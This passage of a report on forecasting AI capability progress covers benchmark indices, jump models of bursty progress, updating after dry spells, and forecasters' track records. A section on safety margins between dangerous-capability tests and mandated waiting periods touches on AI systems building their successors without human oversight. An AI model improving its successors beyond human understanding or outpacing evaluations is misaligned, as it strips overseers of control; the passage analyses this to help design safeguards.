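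Over the same eight months, the best ECI score rose from 158.6, for GPT-5.4 Pro, to 174, for Fable 5.2. Epoch AI puts the usual pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the rise equaled about 13 months of progress at that pace. The trend up to June predicted a score of about 168 by mid-November, with a 90 percent prediction range from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was close to the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend.

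Part of the difference may come from the index itself. Globaia, which charts the ECI, explains that Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift older scores by a few points. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but 169 in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Forecasters should therefore compare models within one version of the index.

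A big jump on one test may not produce a new record on the index. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model took a clear lead on ARC-AGI-3, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But its ECI score was 161.6, slightly below the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, and the index had no new record that month.

Merging tests also hides differences between skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. At the usual pace, that gap equals about five months of progress. An overall score is useful for forecasting general ability, but forecasting software ability requires the software engineering score.

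Scores on other tests have also recently risen from near zero. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems can complete online freelance projects, such as design and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, although Anthropic released them only 12 days apart and their ECI scores differ by less than five points.

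Every model can fail a strict standard even while the index keeps reaching new highs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that led the index. If the next models are a little better, several could pass at about the same time.

### Jumps in other technologies

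Thresholds have also produced sudden jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps of more than about ten years appear rare, with around five verified examples.

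A later survey of 37 technology trends by AI Impacts changed that view somewhat. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events departed from the expected trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear to make these remarkable. People had suggested some of the cases because they looked like jumps, so the survey is not a random sample of technologies.

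The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners. Planes had been improving for 16 years, but none had been able to fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, so their speed had not counted towards the Atlantic record. Their steady progress became visible all at once, as it can on a benchmark where scores have been near the floor. AI Impacts argues that people could have predicted a similar jump, produced by the first intercontinental missile, by following the speed of rockets that couldn't yet cross an ocean.

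Jumps often came with a change in the pace of progress. In 15 of the trends, the growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. One example is superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at about 30 kelvin, roughly the limit physicists had expected. A related material worked above 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The first discovery led researchers to a new group of materials, so it seems to have triggered the later advances.

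AI Impacts describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and some jumps were not followed by a burst of further progress. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money, and shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger one.

By the same measure, the events of 2026 vary widely in size. Six months of work on the most-discussed mathematical problems matched more than 34 years of earlier progress, although that progress came from many separate results. Fable 5.2 was only about five months ahead of the trend on the ECI. Much of the difference is probably because the first figure is based on a count of solved problems and the second on a combination of many test scores.

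### Surges on narrow tasks or gains across many

AI may improve on many tasks together, or it may suddenly master one group of tasks after another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call the first pattern a rising tide and the second crashing waves. Their group, MIT FutureTech, had 41 language models complete about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 work tasks. People with relevant experience then made over 60,000 judgments of the answers.

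The main measure was the share of answers a manager would accept without edits, which was 60 percent across all models. The researchers then estimated how quickly the success rate falls as tasks take people longer. If it falls steeply, a better model can quickly go from failing to succeeding on tasks of a certain length, whereas a gradual decline means it improves a little on tasks of all lengths.

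The success rate fell gently as tasks got longer, from 60 percent to about 53 percent for a tenfold increase in length. The same calculation for METR's tests on software and research tasks gives a fall from 60 percent to about 34 percent. Models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

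How fast this progress appears depends heavily on the measure used. Success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. But the length of tasks that models could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, because success rates fell so slowly with task length that a small rise in success covered much longer tasks. With METR's steeper slope, the same improvement would take almost 11 months to double the length. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate for this reason.

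MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes crashing waves as the exception. The evidence supports this well for the tasks in the study, but the study left out many kinds of work. The researchers kept only tasks on which AI seemed likely to save time, put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words. The models didn't have to use software, handle files or talk to other people. METR's tasks have clearer right and wrong answers, which may be why success on them falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Errors in the estimated task lengths could also make the slope look too gentle, although Mertens and colleagues calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole difference.

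The study also measures how widely gains spread across tasks, which differs from how evenly they arrive over time. If a new training method raised success on every task by ten percentage points in one month, Mertens and colleagues would classify it as a rising tide, even though a forecaster looking three months ahead would have missed a burst. Their estimates cover only six quarters and end in the third quarter of 2025, before the series of mathematical results and the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

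## How bursts change short-term forecasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so extending the trend gives a forecast gain of 3.5 points over the next three months. If progress comes in jumps, this forecast is right on average but a poor guide to any particular three months. A simple model with invented jumps illustrates how far off it could be.

### Jumps at random times

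Assume that progress consists entirely of jumps, such as new methods or models, which arrive as a Poisson process at an average rate of λ per year. Each jump raises the score by a random amount J with mean m, and neither its size nor its timing depends on other jumps. The running total is a compound Poisson process. Over T years, the average number of jumps is λT, so the expected gain is λTm.

The gain varies because both the number of jumps and their sizes vary. The number contributes λTm² to the variance, and the sizes contribute λT times the variance of J. Since the variance of J plus m² equals the average of J², written E[J²], the total is

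variance of the gain = λT · E[J²].

Four jumps a year, averaging 3.5 points each, would match the index's trend. If jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean m, small jumps are common, large ones are rare, and E[J²] is 2m², or 24.5. Over three months the expected number of jumps, λT, is 1, so the expected gain is 3.5 points and the standard deviation is √24.5, or about 4.9 points.

The standard deviation is larger than the expected gain because many quarters have no jump. The chance of a quarter without one is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, and the chance of three or more is 8 percent. The most likely gain is therefore zero, the median is 1.4 points, and about two thirds of quarters fall below the average. The gain exceeds 10.2 points, almost nine months of average progress, in one out of ten quarters.

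Longer forecasts are more accurate relative to the expected gain. The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(2/λT), which is 1.41 at three months, 0.71 at one year and 0.41 at three years. However, the standard deviation itself grows from 4.9 points to 9.9 and then 17.1.

Even if the trend stays the same, short-term forecasts are much less certain when progress comes in fewer, larger jumps. With 40 jumps a year averaging 0.35 points, the relative uncertainty at three months would be 0.45. With one jump a year averaging 14 points, it would be 2.83, and 78 percent of quarters would have no progress.

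Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found a similar effect in a model where AI speeds up its own research. Each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed factor and makes the next one arrive sooner on average. With strong enough feedback, infinitely many improvements arrive in a finite time, which they call the explosion time. Real capability can't become infinite, and they stress that their dates are not forecasts. But their results show how much the timing depends on the size of the improvements:

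| Each improvement raises capability by | Average explosion time | Relative uncertainty | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 0.04 | 15.5–17.9 months | almost none |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 0.14 | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100 percent | 19.0 months | 0.37 | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 900 percent | 25.2 months | 0.65 | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

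All four cases start with the same average growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. Larger improvements delay the explosion on average but make a very early one more likely. The higher chance of a very early explosion depends partly on how Li and colleagues matched the starting rates. They also show that, for a given average time, the date is most predictable when all improvements have the same effect on the pace of research. Variation in size adds uncertainty, as in the index example.

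### When the rate itself varies

So far we have treated λ as known and constant. In practice, forecasters must estimate it, and the true rate may change with staffing, computing power or the supply of promising ideas. Lu and colleagues describe theories of technological progress in which the arrival rate of advances depends on research spending but not on the ideas already in the field. Their counts of new nouns suggest that the supply of ideas changes too.

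To include this uncertainty, let λ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with a mean of four jumps a year and a shape of 2. Its standard deviation is 4/√2, or 2.8 jumps a year. If the rate stays the same throughout the forecast, the relative uncertainty becomes

√(2/(4T) + 1/2).

The 2/(4T) term comes from luck in the timing and size of individual jumps. It shrinks as the forecast gets longer, leaving the 1/2 that comes from not knowing the rate.

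| Length of forecast | Constant, known rate | New rate drawn every quarter | One unknown rate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| One year | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Three years | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Short bursts average out over longer forecasts because good quarters offset bad ones. But a persistently low rate reduces expected progress in every quarter, so the shortfall grows with the length of the forecast. If λ turns out to be two jumps a year instead of four, the expected shortfall is 1.75 points after three months and 21 points after three years.

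For a three-month forecast, the varying rate makes only a moderate difference. The chance of no jump rises from 37 to 44 percent, and the chance of three or more rises from 8 to 11 percent. For a full year, the chance of no jump rises from 2 to 11 percent, and the gain with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded rises from 33 to 42 points.

Whether real bursts average out depends on how long they last. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the NanoGPT speedrun had a busy period and a quiet period, each just under four months long. Swings like these could throw off a quarterly forecast badly but would largely cancel out over three years. A lasting change, such as AI systems taking over much of the research, would not cancel out over that time.

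Yin and Wang found that the variance in the number of records grows roughly as the square of the mean, as it would if rates differed persistently. They describe the result as "short-run predictability and long-run unpredictability". In their reset-and-refine model, relative uncertainty shrinks, but only as 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of attempts. Going from a thousand attempts to a million reduces it by a factor of 1.4. With a known, constant success rate, the same increase would reduce it by a factor of about 32.

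Uncertainty about the rate can also make extremely long waits much more likely. In the model by Li and colleagues, when improvements arrive at random, each one doubles capability, and the strength of the feedback is known, 95 percent of explosions occur within 32 months. They also ran a version without random arrivals in which the strength of the feedback was uncertain, with a range based on a published estimate. Among the cases that explode, the median wait was 17 months, but 15 percent took more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. The average wait was infinite, because feedback that is barely strong enough for an explosion can take almost any length of time to produce one.

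### Forecasting after a dry spell

If jumps arrive at a known, constant rate, a long gap since the last one should not change the forecast. Even if the last jump was a year ago, the chance of no jump in the next quarter is still 37 percent.

The waiting-time formula derived earlier from Yin and Wang's model gives a very different answer. If the last record was Q attempts ago, the chance of waiting more than another w attempts is approximately

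Q/(Q + w).

Under this formula, the median wait after 40 failed attempts is another 40 attempts, with a 25 percent chance that it exceeds 120. After five failed attempts, the median is another five. The average wait is infinite, so forecasters should give the median and a range.

The short formula assumes that the dry spell is a small part of the search. The full version also multiplies by 1/(1 + w/n), the chance that no completely new solution sets a record. If the search has run for 1,000 attempts, the median wait after 40 failures is 37 more attempts, and the chance of waiting more than 120 is 22 percent. If it has run for only 100, the median falls to 24 and the chance to 11 percent, because a completely new solution can still beat the record fairly easily.

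A dry spell can also be informative when the success rate is constant but unknown. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a formula for this case. After S successes in a fixed period T, the chance of no success in a further period t is

(1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)).

The newer formula was developed because the results of Laplace's original rule depend on how one divides up the time. After a decade without an earthquake, Laplace's rule gives a 67 percent chance of another quiet decade if the whole decade counts as one trial, but 52 percent if each year counts as one. The newer formula gives 50 percent for any unit of time.

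With no successes, it reduces to T/(T + t), so after forty failures on a problem that nobody has solved, the justified forecast is the same one that Yin and Wang's short formula gives.

The two approaches differ greatly when a team has a long record of success. Suppose a team had 12 successes in 360 attempts and has since failed 40 times in a row. Treating attempts as units of time, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a median wait of 20 attempts before the 40 failures and 22 after them. The chance of waiting more than another 120 attempts is now 3 percent, compared with 25 percent under the short formula. If the team's success rate is constant, 40 failures are weak evidence against the rate seen over the previous 360 attempts. If the rate has fallen over time, as it did in the agents' research logs, the older successes are a poor guide.

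Updating like this also requires that the rate could plausibly be close to zero. Ord shows that if the rate is certain to be above some minimum, the expected wait stops growing in proportion to the time already spent without success. For example, if a forecaster is sure that each attempt has at least a 1% chance of success, the median wait cannot exceed 69 more attempts, even after a thousand failures.

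The opposite mistake is to expect success too soon on a hard problem. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula in effect adds an imaginary success to the data, so it gives little probability to very low success rates. After one month of work on a famous open problem, it would give an even chance of a solution in the next month. Where experts have good reason to expect a long wait, their estimate should replace the formula's.

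The index example shows how updating works for both quiet and busy periods. The gamma distribution with shape 2 and a mean of four jumps a year is equivalent to having seen two jumps in half a year. After S more jumps in T more years, the expected rate is (2 + S)/(0.5 + T). One quarter of new evidence changes the forecast as follows:

| Jumps in the past quarter | Expected rate per year | Expected gain next quarter | Chance of no jump next quarter |
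|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.3 points | 56% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 points | 42% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 points | 24% |

These updates assume that the rate lasts. If it changes completely every quarter, forecasters can learn nothing about the next quarter from the last one. A lasting rate makes long forecasts less certain at the outset, but it also lets forecasters learn from recent results.

Before revising their forecasts after a period without progress, forecasters should also check how many attempts researchers made in that time, since the lack of progress may only mean that nobody ran any experiments.

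### Smoother trends than the model predicts

The illustrative model is too bursty to describe the best overall capability scores. It implies that more than a third of leading models should lead for over three months, but none since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for much longer than that. Over five months, roughly the time from the June record to mid-November 2026, the model's 90 percent range is 0 to 19 points. Epoch AI's own 90 percent prediction range for mid-November was only about 10 points wide.

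*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also combines many benchmarks into one scale and finds fairly steady progress. It estimates that the leading models improve by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By its conversion, the software tasks they can complete become about 7.6 times longer each year. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have been only slightly too low.

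Part of the conflict comes from assuming four jumps a year. Reasoning models set records on Epoch AI's index about seven times a year, with gains averaging around two points. Using those figures lowers the standard deviation of a three-month forecast from 4.9 to 3.8 points. The releases were also more evenly spaced than a Poisson process would produce, and accounting for that lowers the standard deviation further, to roughly 3 points.

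The model also leaves out steady growth in computation. If computation supplies 58 percent of progress at a constant pace, as the earlier estimates suggest, only the other 42 percent comes in jumps. In the original example, a quarter without a jump would still add 2 points, and the standard deviation would fall to 2.1. A forecast with no steady component therefore works better for discoveries than for an overall index.

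Other simplifications could make the model too confident. Large advances may make further ones more likely, in which case their size and timing aren't independent. Forecasters also have to estimate the average jump from a few past cases. A typical index score is uncertain by about three points, nearly as much as a whole quarter's expected gain, so an apparent jump may partly be measurement error.

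The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a specific capability can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. For example, AI models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. Steady growth in an overall score therefore doesn't justify a narrow forecast range for a particular dangerous ability.

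### Ranges, sizes and laboratory logs

Forecasters can account for bursts by giving both a range and the chance of no progress. In the illustrative case, an 80 percent range for three months runs from 0 to 10.2 points. The chance of no gain is 37 percent, so a quarter without a gain would be ordinary and would not show that progress had stopped.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) recommends comparing several quantitative models, combining their forecasts and revising them often. For instance, a forecaster who thinks the jump model and a perfectly steady trend are equally likely would put the chance of no gain at 18 percent. The forecaster could then reweight the models after each quarter, giving the steady trend more weight if the index keeps rising by close to 3.5 points.

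Estimating the timing and size of jumps separately also helps. If jump sizes are exponentially distributed, predicting the number of jumps perfectly would remove only half the variance, because the other half comes from their sizes. Similarly, the speedrun's two busiest quarters in 2024 and 2025 had equal numbers of records but very different speedups.

Forecasts also depend on how much jump sizes vary around their average. Suppose nine tenths of jumps add 1.5 points and the rest add 21.5. The average is still 3.5 points, and there are still four jumps a year. But the three-month gain that progress has a 5 percent chance of exceeding rises from 13.7 to 23 points. There is about a one in three chance that a record of ten jumps would include no large one. Forecasters therefore need to consider jumps larger than any in their data, particularly when planning for the worst case.

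Laboratories' own logs can improve estimates of both timing and size. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the hit rate, and a laboratory often knows roughly how many attempts it plans to make. A company that plans 60 large experiments next quarter, with a hit rate of 1 in 60, should expect one success. If a chip delay halves the number of experiments, the chance of no success rises from about 37 to 61 percent. The company can update its forecast immediately, while outsiders may notice the slowdown only when a new model is late.

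Insiders can also see from logs which improvements have succeeded but not yet reached the public. Suppose a company has tested a method that will add five points to a model it plans to release next quarter. Insiders should expect a gain of 8.5 points that quarter, 5 from the new method and 3.5 from other jumps at their usual rate. Outsiders still expect 3.5 and consider a quarter without progress quite likely. *From AGI to ASI* lists the efficiency gains of leading laboratories among the indicators worth tracking, but outsiders can only estimate those gains indirectly.

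Independent evaluators inside the companies might reduce this gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Their main purpose is to check safety practices, but evaluators who could see how many experiments a company runs, what share of them succeed and how large the unreleased gains are would often learn about a burst before it affected any public benchmark. They would still have to allow for improvements that fail in larger models.

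### Safety margins between evaluations

AI companies test models for dangerous abilities and may strengthen their safeguards when a model approaches a threshold. Because research continues between tests, they need to act while the model is still some distance below it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The jump model gives a rough idea of how far below the threshold companies might need to act to allow for bursts.

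The next table assumes that the dangerous ability follows the illustrative index and that improvements are available in a model as soon as they are found. The margin is the gain that has a 5 percent chance of being exceeded before the next test.

| Time between tests | Average gain | Margin if all progress comes in jumps | Margin if 58 percent of progress is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
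| 60 days | 2.3 points | 10.7 points | 5.8 points |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 13.6 points | 7.7 points |

If all progress came in jumps, a company that allowed only for average growth over 90 days would exceed its margin about a third of the time. Testing every 14 days instead of every 90 makes the interval more than six times shorter, but the margin needed is only 3.4 times smaller because a single jump can use up most of it.

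Companies could also test after every substantial improvement. The margin would then have to cover only one jump, and only 5 percent of jumps exceed 10.5 points. If a burst tripled the rate of jumps, this margin would stay at 10.5 points, while the margin for quarterly tests would rise from 13.7 to 27 points. Testing at fixed dates is therefore riskiest when progress speeds up unexpectedly. Amodei's proposed legislation partly addresses this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally.

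The same legislation includes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The period would initially last "perhaps 60 to 90 days", according to the proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It is meant to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, but it would also give evaluators more time to test the model.

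Research would continue during the wait, because people and older AI models could keep working. In the illustrative case, there is a 52 percent chance of no jump in 60 days and a 37 percent chance of none in 90, but also an 8 percent chance of three or more in 90 days. The next model could therefore be much more capable than the one the evaluators have just tested, and the company would need to run the tests again on the new model.

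Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are highly uncertain. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Lifland supports the idea but recommends a longer wait.

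Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. If the company continued it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland expects median delays of about two weeks for AI research and four for white-collar work. Postponing a model's pre-training by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate and considers six more generations of Claude models, for which the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

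A waiting period would affect some bursts more than others. If a new model would otherwise help researchers find further improvements immediately, the wait delays those improvements but doesn't necessarily reduce their number, so they may arrive together later. The wait would do little about a burst that starts with a published idea or a new chip, since researchers could use either without the new model.

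Li and colleagues studied a related delay between the discovery of an improvement and its use in research. In their deterministic model, any fixed delay prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still accelerate. With a three-month delay and the same feedback strength as in their other examples, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system whose capability had grown 100-fold by one date would have grown about 10,000-fold in total 6.4 months later. The proof requires a delay before any improvement can speed up research, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only the use of significantly more capable models.

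Some safety measures take much longer than 90 days to prepare. In the version of Li and colleagues' model without a delay, where each improvement doubles capability, the expected time until the explosion is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time. A planner who relied on this average would start a twelve-month response when the expected doubling time was 2.8 months, and would be too late about half the time. To be ready with 95 percent probability, the planner would have to start while it was still at least 5.6 months. Waiting for a more precise date wouldn't help much, because in this model the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining.

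## How forecasts have fared and how to tell a burst from lasting acceleration

A forecaster can allow for bursts correctly and still miss year after year if they assume the wrong average rate of progress. Most forecasts of AI progress since early 2025 were too low, either because there was an unusual burst or because forecasters had underestimated the average rate.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

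In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events), AI experts, the heads of AI companies and the general public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. The experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Only the company heads tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. When they expected something within six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well.

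| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
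| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In the August 2025 forecast, Todd also expected a score of 97 percent in 2030. The best score was already 40 percent by the end of 2025, and nine months later it was close to 97 percent. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, also rose faster than Todd had forecast. Both of Todd's forecasts were above the forecasting panel's average.

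Some forecasts did well. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

### Why most misses fell on one side

Bursts alone shouldn't make most forecasts too low. In the jump model, a forecaster who knows the true average gain and always predicts it will guess too high in about two thirds of quarters and 57 percent of years, because a few large gains pull the average up. A forecaster who always predicts the median will guess too low half the time. When most forecasts are too low, the more likely explanation is that forecasters underestimated the trend.

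But counting each miss separately overstates the evidence, because one burst can make many forecasts too low at once. A model that gets better at mathematics, for example, usually gets better at programming too. If the errors of n forecasts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the forecasts carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts.

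Scoring forecasts before their deadline also catches those that were too low but not those that were too high. If a score has already passed someone's December forecast by October, the forecast was too low, but no forecast can be shown to be too high until the end of December. Early scoring doesn't explain a miss as large as 94 percent against 32, but it probably makes the overall record look more one-sided than it will in January.

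Todd gives two reasons the forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully allowed for the shape of benchmark curves. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much extra ability as going from 10 to 20 percent, and more than three times as much as going from 10 to 12. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts became more accurate, so the early misses were probably not just bad luck.

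People who assumed a faster trend from the beginning did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people who forecast the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
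| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The survey recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of those who answered expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

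Even this group underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year when the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would have raised a typical forecast only to about $19 billion.

### AI models that predict advances too late

AI models make a similar mistake when forecasting scientific advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on CUSP, a collection of 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. For many of the advances, the models had to name the month in which the result would become public, and all six tended to answer too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 6.5 months.

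Other questions asked whether an advance would happen, which of four methods would achieve it, and how the model would solve the problem. The results for AI research, averaged over the six models, were:

| Task | AI research | Average of all fields | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it happens | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Which method works | 54% | 61% | 25% |
| Proposing a solution (out of 10) | 4.0 | 4.0 | – |
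| Date score (out of 1) | 0.46 | 0.27 | – |

The date score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an average of 0.46 means that the predicted dates for AI were off by at least 7.7 months on average. That error is far too large for a three-month forecast, although the models did better on AI than on any other field. Llama 3.3 predicted the dates for AI best but was the worst of the six models at choosing the method. It tends to predict early dates, so its high date score may reflect that bias more than any understanding of the research.

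The date score doesn't distinguish early errors from late ones. In one AI example, the models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified would rise from 79.6 to 83 percent. It did so the next month, earlier than every model had predicted.

Part of the lateness comes from how the test selects advances. Suppose waiting times for advances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months, and a perfect forecaster predicts the median wait, 16.6 months, for each one. If the test includes only advances that arrive within 12 months, every prediction will be too late, by 11 months on average. CUSP likewise leaves out advances that hadn't happened by March 2026. The effect should be strongest for GPT-5.4, whose training data ran to August 2025, leaving only seven months for new advances to enter the test.

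When both had the same information, people predicted the dates of 100 AI advances somewhat better than GPT-4o, scoring 0.65 against 0.54. They were also right 73 percent of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. But they answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, though hindsight may still have helped them.

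### What experts expected of faster AI research

A lasting change of pace would matter most if AI systems sped up AI research. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. They measured progress as growth in effective compute, which is growth in training computation multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better methods.

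The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Both groups thought that methods applied after pre-training were the most likely to speed up, and that a large acceleration in physical computation was unlikely.

The question is a good test of lasting acceleration because it covers a long period. A burst can triple progress for a few months, but would almost never triple it over the whole period. In the jump model with four jumps a year, the chance of at least three times the average gain is 9 percent for a given quarter and about 0.1 percent for a given two-year period.

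METR also asked how the answers would change if AI systems passed certain tests. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' estimate would rise to 18 percent, while the experts' would barely move, to 20.5 percent. Neither group would learn much from better-than-human scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected them by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

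This pilot had 18 participants, whose answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. It is useful mainly for its definition of acceleration and for showing which evidence would change people's minds.

### A burst that looks like a steeper trend

A short invented series shows how easily luck can look like a change of pace. Suppose an index starts at 100, gains an average of 3 points a quarter, and nothing about the underlying research ever changes:

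| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 103 | 105 | 109 | 110 | 113 | 115 | 121 | 128 | 133 | 133 | 134 | 136 |

After quarter 9, an analyst would see that gains averaged 2.5 points in the first six quarters and 6 in the last three. A standard t-test comparing the two periods gives a p-value of 0.002. Extending the new pace gives a forecast of 151 for quarter 12, 15 points too high. A second analyst who looks only at quarters 10 to 12 would see an average gain of 1 point and might conclude that progress had plateaued.

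The t-test is misleading because the analyst chose where to divide the series after seeing the gains. If we shuffle the first nine gains, the three largest end up next to each other in one out of 12 orders, which is a little unusual but much more likely than one in 500. Stretches like these are also common in the jump model with four jumps a year, where 12 percent of nine-month periods have at least twice the average gain and 22 percent have a third of the average or less.

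More data would eventually settle the question. Let d be the difference between the two possible average gains per quarter, and s the standard deviation of a single quarter's gain. The average of n further quarters has a standard deviation of s/√n. If we put the dividing line halfway between the two averages and accept a 5 percent chance of error on either side, we need

n = (3.29 × s/d)² ≈ 10.8 × s²/d².

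The number of further quarters depends heavily on how uneven progress normally is:

| Standard deviation of a quarter's gain | To tell 6 points a quarter from 3 | To tell 1 point a quarter from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 quarters | 3 quarters |
| 2 points | 5 quarters | 11 quarters |
| 4 points | 20 quarters | 44 quarters |

The invented series has a standard deviation of about 2, so the first analyst would need five more quarters and the second almost three more years. If progress were fully bursty, with a standard deviation of about 4, the first would need five years and the second 11.

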